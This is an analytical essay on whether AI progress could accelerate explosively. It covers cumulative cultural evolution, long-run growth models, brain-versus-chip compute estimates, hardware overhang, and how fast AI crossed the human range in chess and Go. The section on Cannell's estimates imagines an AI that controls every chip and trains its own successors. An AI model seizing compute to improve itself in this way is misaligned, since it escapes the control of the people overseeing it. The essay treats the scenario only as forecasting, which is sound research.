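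Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes. Most of the students belonged to chains of eight "generations", in which each generation studied planes made by the one before. When students saw only one earlier plane, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the eighth, but it did not clearly improve when they saw two or four. Students who worked alone, making eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres, though they had more practice than anyone in the chains.

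Fay and colleagues suggest that the students in larger groups had too much to remember. They had to study every plane, including the bad ones, whereas in earlier experiments that favoured large groups, people could choose to copy only the best. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* gives a more extreme example. When 1.2 million people played a Pokémon game together online, they took 394 hours to finish it, while a single child needs about 25. They were all steering the same character, so most of their effort cancelled out.

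### Lost skills in Tasmania

The best-known argument that population size matters concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanian technology then became simpler because too few people were left to learn from each other.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The expected change in the highest level of skill is:

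*change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)*

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. If α is seven times β, the skill lasts only if there are at least 616 learners. If α is eight times β, the skill needs about 1,670. Hard skills therefore need far more people than easy ones, and a shrinking population should lose its hardest skills first.

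According to Fay and colleagues, critics led by Krist Vaesen doubted both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological record that Henrich wanted to explain. For example, learners scattered across an island may not know who is most skilled, or may prefer to learn from their parents. A later review of the evidence argued that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but also made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes, which is close to the opposite of what the model predicts.

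Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues studied 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no such link. Even where the link exists, it could be partly because better tools increase population by letting people feed more children.

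Researchers have also disagreed about the results of one laboratory experiment on group size. Maxime Derex's team had 366 male students play a 15-round game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, as described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students learned to draw a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. The team reported that larger groups were better at keeping and improving both skills. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

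The disagreement is partly about whether to count groups or individuals. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated an 80% chance that a lone player would end up drawing the arrowhead. If the other 20% drew nets, and players chose independently, at least one person would be drawing nets in 36% of pairs and 97% of groups of 16. A larger group can therefore preserve a skill without making any of its members better at it. The reply did find that individuals in larger groups drew nets slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

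Population size probably matters for some skills and societies, but Tasmania is weak evidence of this. The case for shared knowledge doesn't depend on Tasmania, because people clearly build on what others have discovered, even if we don't know how many people this requires.

### Whether there was a leap

Human brains have changed little over the past 12,000 years, but people have come to achieve far more together. The population grew from about 4 million at the start of that period to roughly 1 billion in 1800, doubling about once every 1,500 years. It then grew to 8 billion by 2022, doubling about once every 75 years. Output per person also rose enormously after 1800.

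The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993):

1. Anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and more people have more ideas. Technology therefore improves faster in a larger population.
2. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, so population grew along with technology.
3. Together these imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

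If *P* is the population and *k* is a constant, this gives *dP/dt = kP²*. Under Kremer's equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took 1,000 years, the next would take 500, then 250, and the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. That can't happen, so the equation must stop working at some point. It fitted Kremer's estimates of world population fairly well until the second half of the twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children.

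Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, which is their order by size. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. The pattern fits his theory, but there are only five cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could farm.

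In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by rapid changes. In one version of his model, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. The doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, although the world economy had not fully reached that rate. Hanson thought this pattern weakly suggested that another, much faster period might follow.

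In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a smooth curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his central projection, output becomes infinite around 2047. Roodman didn't take this as a literal forecast, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts.

The early data are poor. Nobody counted the world's population 12,000 years ago, and economists often estimate ancient output by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at what each person needed to survive. So we can't be confident whether growth sped up smoothly, as in Kremer's and Roodman's models, or in steps, as in Hanson's.

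But the overall acceleration doesn't depend on precise figures. If the population 12,000 years ago was 40 million instead of 4 million, it doubled about every 2,500 years until 1800. If it was only 400,000, it doubled about every 1,000 years. Both rates are far slower than the doubling every 75 years since 1800.

So there was a leap in shared knowledge and technology, though not in individual minds, and brain hardware didn't prevent it. The leap took a very long time to begin, however, and Kremer's explanation still gives brains an important role, because it depends on how many there are. For most of history, the only way to get more minds working on a problem was to feed and raise more people.

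### Whether civilisation improves linearly

Chollet accepts that civilisation improves itself, but thinks its progress has been linear, adding about the same amount in every period. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he pointed out that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet in his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. He thought that rapid growth in resources had only made up for discoveries becoming harder to find.

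If each discovery takes twice as much work as the last, and scientists double the amount of work they do every ten years, they will make one discovery every ten years. Chollet used the same reasoning to argue that a self-improving AI would soon slow down unless its computing resources kept growing exponentially.

Chollet supported this with a simple simulation. A field starts with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random value and requires a random amount of resources. Researchers arrive one after another, and each chooses the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that their resources allow. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that the value of the work falls exponentially from one researcher to the next.

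These three figures don't support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each value would be the same fraction of the one before, but here the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The figures fit much better with a rule in which the total value of discoveries grows with the square root of total effort, which predicts 801, 332 and 255. If that rule held, each doubling of total effort would increase total value by about 41%, so exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress until the field began to run out of discoveries. Chollet described the model as trivial and said he had no data to test it.

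His critics mostly cite other measures. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, writes that a glance at world economic output is enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. Crivello adds that output per person has also risen steeply over the past 500 years, so population growth isn't the whole explanation. Windows on Theory's *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that science speeds itself up. For example, quantum physics helped people build better computers, which physicists now use for simulations.

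Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blames badly run human institutions and wouldn't expect a single AI to have the same problem. He offers little evidence for this. If good ideas are getting harder to find, an AI would face the same difficulty however well it was organised.

The two sides can both be right about the facts, because they are measuring different things:

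| What we measure | How it has grown |
|---|---|
| World population until about 1960 | Faster than exponentially |
| World output in recent decades | Roughly exponentially |
| Number of scientists in the twentieth century | Roughly exponentially |
| Major advances in physics since 1890 | About linearly, in Chollet's judgement |

Even a single quantity can look exponential or linear. If an economy grows by 3% a year, its output grows exponentially, doubling about every 23 years, but the number of doublings grows linearly. Someone who feels that each doubling improves life by about the same amount will describe the economy's progress as linear.

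To judge how powerful AI could become, it seems more useful to measure what civilisation can do than how impressive its discoveries are. A country with twice the output can build twice as many power stations or computers, even if its physicists are no closer to a new theory. On measures of capability such as output, Chollet's claim of linear progress is wrong for most of the past 10,000 years.

His stronger point is that a system can improve itself without growing ever faster. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel. Intel uses its own chips to design better ones, yet it hasn't grown explosively, and its percentage growth has slowed as it has become larger. But Intel depends on the rest of the economy, and the long-run record suggests that a whole economy can speed up when enough of its parts improve together.

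### Waiting for knowledge and sharing it

If knowledge is the main limit on progress, a much smarter AI could still be slow to improve on what people know. It would have to wait for cells to grow, materials to wear out and patients to recover. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, even a researcher who could think instantly would finish only twice as fast. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents working on better software would soon run into other limits, such as energy and hardware production.

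Yudkowsky answers that a learner can need some experience without needing a lot of it. A person may need three decades to learn something that an AI could learn from the same world in three days. This seems plausible where an AI can practise in an accurate simulation or draw on existing data, but less so where nobody has yet collected the data, as with the long-term effects of a new drug.

AI also avoids some of the limits that slowed the growth of human knowledge. Every child starts from nothing, and much of what experts know is lost when they die. As Chollet points out, researchers also spend longer in training as knowledge grows, and each masters a smaller part of it. Developers can copy what one AI has learned to a million others. They can also train an AI on books, scientific papers and software, so it doesn't need to repeat the thousands of years of work that produced them.

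This inheritance could bring an AI to the edge of human knowledge quickly, but going further would still require new discoveries. Copies of the same AI might be worse at making such discoveries than an equal number of different people, because the copies might all try the same ideas. In the totem experiment, by contrast, about five out of six players found something nobody else in their group had.

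Sharing everything at once may make this worse. Derex and Boyd also tested groups of six split into two partly connected teams of three. Everyone in these groups built a totem, compared with 87% in the fully connected groups, but the two kinds of group had similar average scores. Derex and Boyd think the separate teams explored more possibilities before they shared their results. AI developers could copy this arrangement by training their systems differently or keeping some of them apart for a while.

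## Comparing brains and computers: which limits machines escape and which they meet

Computers free AI from most of the physical limits on brains, but AI has physical limits of its own. The table compares brains and AI on the six limits that make up the hardware explanation in its broad sense. The data-centre figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, and describe a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic.

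| Limit | Human brain | AI | Does AI escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 86 billion neurons inside a skull | The equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips at one site | Yes |
| Energy | About 20 watts | About 1.1 billion watts at one site | Yes, if someone pays |
| Signal speed | At most about 200 firings a second | About two billion cycles a second | Mostly |
| Adding parts | Impossible | Possible, but new chips take months or years to arrive | Mostly |
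| Copying | Impossible | Easy, but every running copy needs chips | Mostly |
| Editing | Almost impossible | Easy to do, but hard to do usefully | Partly |

A chip can take about ten million steps in the time a neuron needs for one. Yudkowsky thinks a skilled designer could therefore build general intelligence that uses fewer operations than a brain, because some tasks take far fewer operations when done one step after another than all at once. The engineer Jacob Cannell disagrees, replying in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that a chip working through one step at a time leaves nearly all of its circuits idle. A modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors and gets the most done when they work at the same time, as neurons do, and today's AI programs already work this way. If Cannell is right, fast steps don't let a machine think with little computing power, but an AI with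 enough chips could still think much faster than a person.

Of the limits on brains, the difficulty of editing is the one AI escapes least. Developers can change any parameter in a trained AI, but they rarely know which changes would help. To get a better system, they usually train a new one, which takes a lot of compute.

### How much compute would match a brain

To compare data centres with brains, researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every mental task a brain can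 do.

This is different from asking how many FLOP per second a brain performs, since neurons don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers. It is also different from asking for the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares it to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

He gave most weight to estimating what it would take to imitate the signals between brain cells:

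1. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second.
2. A simple model of how one signal affects the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.
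3. Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. Models of this take between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of about 10^11 neurons, which gives the same range again.
4. Learning plausibly fits within this range too. Brains also use other signals, such as slow chemical ones and local electric fields. Carlsmith guesses that these add little, because they are slower, less precise or rarer than ordinary firing, or have no clear role in mental tasks.

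His other methods gave a wider spread of results:

| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Imitating the signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up a simple model of the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit on a 20-watt computer | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
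| Comparing how fast brains and computers move information | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The visual cortex estimate shows how much guesswork these methods need. The image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP per second. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that the brain uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity for this task. He called his figures for both assumptions "very made-up". Together they imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

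The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It applies to computers that erase bits as they run, as ordinary ones do. A brain might work differently, so Carlsmith doesn't treat the limit as a strict ceiling.

He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. This is the midpoint, in powers of ten, of the signalling method's range, and also his median for the kind of brain model he took most seriously. He found the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones. For example, neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%.

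Carlsmith (2020) warns in the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. He also assumed that the computer had all the memory it needed, which real computers often lack. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for his brain simulation, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

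Cannell puts the brain's capacity at a much lower 10 terabytes, but that is still about 100 times the memory of a high-end AI chip. So a chip that matched a brain in FLOP per second could have far less memory. Chips also work best when every part of a network is active, whereas only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so Cannell thinks a chip needs about 10^16 FLOP per second to match 10^14 synaptic operations.

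### Thirty years of learning

A person has usually learned a profession by age 30, so 30 years is a reasonable length for a brain's "training". Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP.

Developers have already used far more computation than this to train a single AI. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, whose training run is the largest Epoch knows of.

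| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of learning | GPT-4's training compared with this | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | One-fifth as much | 5 times as much |

Even if the brain computes at the top of Carlsmith's main range, training Grok 4 used several human lifetimes' worth of brain compute, yet the model could not do all the intellectual work of a capable adult.

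One objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already designed their brains. The total is vastly larger if we count the search that produced this design. The design must be fairly compact, since the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. But a short design can still be hard to find, just as a ten-character password can take centuries to guess.

### Brains per megawatt

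Brains look much better when we compare energy use. Epoch's September 2026 ranking put the power capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. At 20 watts each, that is enough for about 47 million brains. (The metabolic figures given earlier imply about 25 watts, which would lower this to 38 million.)

New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts could power 55 million brains. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate of what it takes to match a brain. If that estimate is right, the site matches only 700,000 brains and is about 80 times less energy-efficient than they are. If 10^13 FLOP per second is enough, the site matches 70 million brains and is slightly more efficient, while if 10^17 is needed, it matches only 7,000. We are too uncertain about how much computation the brain does to say how far chips are behind in energy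 efficiency.

Inefficiency matters less to a machine than to an animal, because the machine's owners can buy more electricity. Running at full speed, New Carlisle could perform as many operations in about 23 minutes as a brain performs in thirty years. No brain could use extra energy to finish its work that much sooner.

### What is missing if compute is not

If developers already use more compute than a lifetime of human learning, something else may be holding AI back. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks it is the learning algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues as follows:

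1. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and works more or less as a single general learning method.
2. That method is simple enough for a small genome to specify, and people have used it to invent farming, science and computers without any change to its design.
3. Nobody knows how it works. If a theory of the cortex were correct and complete, researchers could turn it into a program with human abilities, and no such program exists.
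4. So a far more efficient way of learning is waiting for someone to discover it.

Byrnes guesses that an AI using this method could learn and run on something like a single gaming graphics card. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he called 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, reaches 8.3 × 10^13. He expects superintelligence at most about two years after the method first does anything impressive. Such an AI could have more neurons than a person, run faster, and merge what many copies of it had learned.

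The amount of practice AI needs fits the idea that brains learn more efficiently. AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go in three days, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, roughly one-ninetieth as many. Machines can make up the difference in Go because they can play games against themselves very quickly, but they can't run millions of clinical trials or found millions of companies. A shortage of data could therefore hold back an inefficient learner even if it had plenty of compute.

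The lifetime comparison doesn't show that anyone is close to finding a better method. Knowing that 10^24 FLOP is enough for a brain gives us almost no guidance on how to use that computation. Byrnes accepts that one missing idea rarely delays a valuable technology for long, though it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also believes that large language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. If he is wrong, AI could reach human level through larger and better versions of existing systems, without ever matching the brain's efficiency.

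### The hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is a situation in which much more computing power is available than the first human-level AI needs to run. Our ancestors had nothing like it. When one of them was born slightly cleverer than the rest, there was no store of empty brains for that person's mind to occupy. The argument that an overhang would cause a fast takeoff goes like this:

1. Companies keep making more and better chips whether or not anybody knows how to build human-level AI.
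2. If software is the missing part, chips may be plentiful by the time somebody finds it.
3. The developers could then run the new AI in huge numbers, at high speed or in a much larger version, without waiting for any new hardware.

An overhang could arise even if training the first human-level AI took all of its developer's compute, because training an AI takes far more compute than running it. Training ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, took about a billion times as much compute as using it to classify one image. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as training Grok 4 did, and lasts 100 days. The computers must then perform about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second to run, the same computers could run nearly 60,000 copies the day after training ends.

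AI Impacts accepts that copies could appear quickly but denies that this would cause a sudden jump. Each copy would replace a program that was only slightly worse, as in its example of the audio player. Its reply about brain size also applies here. If extra hardware helps so much, developers will already be using as much as they can when AI reaches human level.

Developers seem to behave this way. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest runs therefore take a growing share of that capacity. If both trends continued, the share would rise tenfold in five to six years.

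Companies hold some compute back from their largest training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000. He thinks using around half of them on one run for three months would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Using all 500,000 would have made the run only about two and a half times as large, far short of the hundredfold gaps that people often imagine.

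Other reserves of compute are larger. Epoch AI reports that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's AI compute, so a company with a much better AI might be able to rent or buy more. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected another to be able to repeat it over 225 times a month by the end of 2027. Developers could therefore quickly try many versions of a new method if each needed only as much compute as GPT-4's training.

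AI Impacts allows that progress could still jump if somebody discovered a single powerful algorithm, which is what Byrnes expects. If he is right that a mind needs only one gaming card, New Carlisle alone could run about 8 million minds. He also argues that the gains from hardware, speed and copying could all be used up before AI reaches human level only if some other obstacle slowed progress, and he can't see what that obstacle would be. A reader who expects language models to improve gradually can answer that the obstacle is the long series of small improvements they need. The disagreement about overhang is therefore mostly about whether AI is missing one large idea or many small ones.

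### Power, chips, memory and money

AI's own hardware limits are most obvious in its supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output also appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

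Besides processor production, supplies of high-bandwidth memory and special packaging limit how many advanced AI chips can be made. The memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, and the packaging joins the two. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Brains have less trouble moving data, because synapses both store information and help to process it.

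Faster memory and better connections between chips can make up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Money may become the tightest limit. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and three more years at that pace would raise it from $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion. Anthropic could pay for that only if its AI earned a substantial share of the world's income.

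During a very fast takeoff, an AI would have to make do with the chips that already existed. Cannell used this to estimate how quickly it could improve:

- He counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world in 2023, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day.
- He estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and supposed that each level above that would take ten times as much as the last.
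- If human level takes 10^26, an AI that somehow controlled every chip would need about ten days to train its first successor.
- If it takes 10^24, the AI could train two successors in little more than a day, but the third would take about ten days more.

These figures are already out of date. New Carlisle alone has at least 70% of the computing power that Cannell counted for the whole world, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips to equal another two million H100s. More chips would shorten each of his waiting times. But training Grok 4 took five times as much compute as his highest estimate and did not produce a human-level AI, so current methods may need more compute than he expected. Neither change affects his general point that if each level takes ten times as much compute as the last, an AI with a fixed number of chips soon has to wait for more.

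### Whether improvement gets harder

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion by a more abstract route. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the effort an AI puts into improving itself is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence might go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in successive rounds. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4.

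Benthall then looked for limits on one essential part of intelligence, the ability to make predictions. He found four ways to improve it:

- **Accuracy.** An AI can calculate more exactly what its evidence implies, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It can find faster ways to calculate, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- **Starting assumptions.** It needs some assumptions before it has seen any evidence, and by definition it can't use evidence to choose them.
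- **Data.** It can collect more or better data, but for this it has to deal with the outside world.

He concluded that an AI can't improve very far just by rewriting itself, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. Both depend on its surroundings and may become harder to get.

The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far current AI is from reaching them. If an AI's calculations could become a million times faster before reaching the hardware limit, that limit would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion. His point about starting assumptions is also weaker in practice than in theory, because developers regularly try several designs for a learning system and keep the one that learns best, and an AI could do the same. Byrnes uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, because he expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody finds the right method.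 The formula doesn't help decide between them, since nobody has measured recalcitrance or agreed on a unit for it.

### How much more the same chips could do

An AI could improve a great deal without new hardware if algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, can rise quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. If human-level AI became cheaper at these rates, then after a year the chips needed to run one copy could run 9 to 900 copies.

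Prices are only a rough guide to algorithmic efficiency, though, because they also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. The estimates also measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, and making an ability cheaper may be much easier than creating a new one. Developers who want to match an earlier system already know that it can be done, and can often train a smaller model on its answers.

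In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes says he finds it somewhat misleading to claim, as is common, that many small algorithmic improvements have added up to enormous gains. He thinks whatever truth the claim has comes from language models' dependence on data and compute. If so, we might learn little about a different kind of AI from past rates of improvement.

Comparing Grok 4 with a human learner gives another rough measure of what better algorithms could do. If a brain uses 10^24 FLOP to learn over thirty years and training Grok 4 took 500 times as much, a method as efficient as the brain's could get at least 500 times as much out of the same chips. Across Carlsmith's main range, this figure varies from 5 to 50,000. Algorithms more efficient than the brain's, if they are possible, would raise it further.

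### Whether brains are already efficient

Cannell argues that brains are close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that a designer could improve one quality, such as energy use, only by giving up another, such as speed or size. A young technology usually starts far from this point and improves quickly, then slows down as it gets closer. Cannell's example is video games. Programmers learned to use almost everything that each new generation of hardware could offer, but even the best programmer could not make an old Atari console run a modern game.

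Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. Cannell doesn't dispute the size of this gap, but he doubts that engineers could close it without unacceptable trade-offs. If a brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, using a million times less energy would leave about one electronvolt per operation. He considers that too little for an ordinary computer to work reliably. A computer that never erased information could in theory use less, but it would probably have to be enormous, slow or very sensitive to errors.

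Cannell makes a similar case about software. Neural networks have been evolving for about 500 million years, and distantly related animals have evolved similar solutions. AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too, so he thinks a dramatically better approach is unlikely to exist. This argument is weaker than his argument about energy, because evolution could only produce designs that were made of neurons and reachable through small changes.

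A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objected that the argument "proves too much", since it would also imply that humans couldn't have gone far beyond other animals. Either chimpanzee brains are efficient, and that didn't prevent a leap from chimpanzees to people, or evolution can leave brains inefficient and may have done so with ours.

Human brains have three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains but seem to use about as much energy per neuron, so part of the leap in intelligence may have come from having more neurons of about the same efficiency. AI could grow in the same way on a far larger scale, since a data centre can draw as much power as tens of millions of brains. So even if Cannell is right about efficiency, he has shown only that AI would have to grow mainly by adding chips. Its growth would then depend on how fast factories can make them, and the world's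 stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

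## What happened when AI systems reached human level at particular tasks

If human intelligence is limited only by the biology of brains, machines should have no special difficulty exceeding it. We can check this on tasks such as chess, where records of machine ability go back decades. If programs had caught up with the best players and then stopped improving, this would suggest a barrier near human level that biology doesn't explain.

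### How long machines took to catch up

AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the human range on several tasks, starting when a program first did about as well as a beginner and ending when one first did about as well as the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
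| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much against them. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A program from 1957 seems to have played at about 800, although the evidence is poor. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached 2,902. The period is 40 years if it ends in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

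AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives rougher dates, because it relies mostly on Wikipedia articles that contradict each other. In 1994 the program Chinook took the world title without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games, and then Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses an indirect argument to choose 2017 as the year AI reached the level of the best human player. In May of that year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a match against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A version revealed in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 363 Elo points. Even if the May version would have won only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been his equal.

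*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its end date on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which won 5–0 against a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's standings. The date therefore marks a high professional level, not the very best. AI also compares less well with human players if it can't give commands faster than human hands can.

Recognising photographs is the exception, as AI took only three years to cross the range of human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five untrained people had error rates of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, and the better of two people who had practised had an error rate of 5.1%. The program AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and a successor reached 4.5% in 2015. The human range here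 is based on seven people, none of whom had trained for years as a chess champion does. If people trained professionally to recognise photographs, the range would probably be wider and AI would probably have taken longer to cross it.

AI can also take a long time to close a small gap with human performance. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye. According to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first program for this task, in 1996, caught 88% of cases, compared with 82% for the average eye specialist. But it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with the specialists' 95%. No program did as well as specialists on both measures until 2016. Johnson puts the delay at about ten years, but 1996 and 2016 are twenty years apart.

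### Whether progress changed speed at human level

Chess has the best records of what happened when AI systems reached human level. From 1957 to 2006 the best programs gained about 2,100 Elo points, or 43 a year. By July 2020 they had gained another 656, or 47 a year. Their progress didn't slow as they passed the best humans, and it sped up only slightly.

The later years show the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other. The best rating rose roughly linearly from 1984 to 2018, apart from the jump mentioned earlier, which AI Impacts here dates to 2008 and puts at about four years of progress. Around that time, a much stronger program appeared and the association moved some programs to faster computers.

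Progress in Go was less regular, and it sped up near the top of the human range. In 1997 the best program could beat an 11-year-old only with an enormous head start of 11 stones. Faster processors had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chess programs could use the same processors to look further ahead. Better search methods then helped Go programs, and by 2011 one was as good as a strong amateur. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in March 2016.

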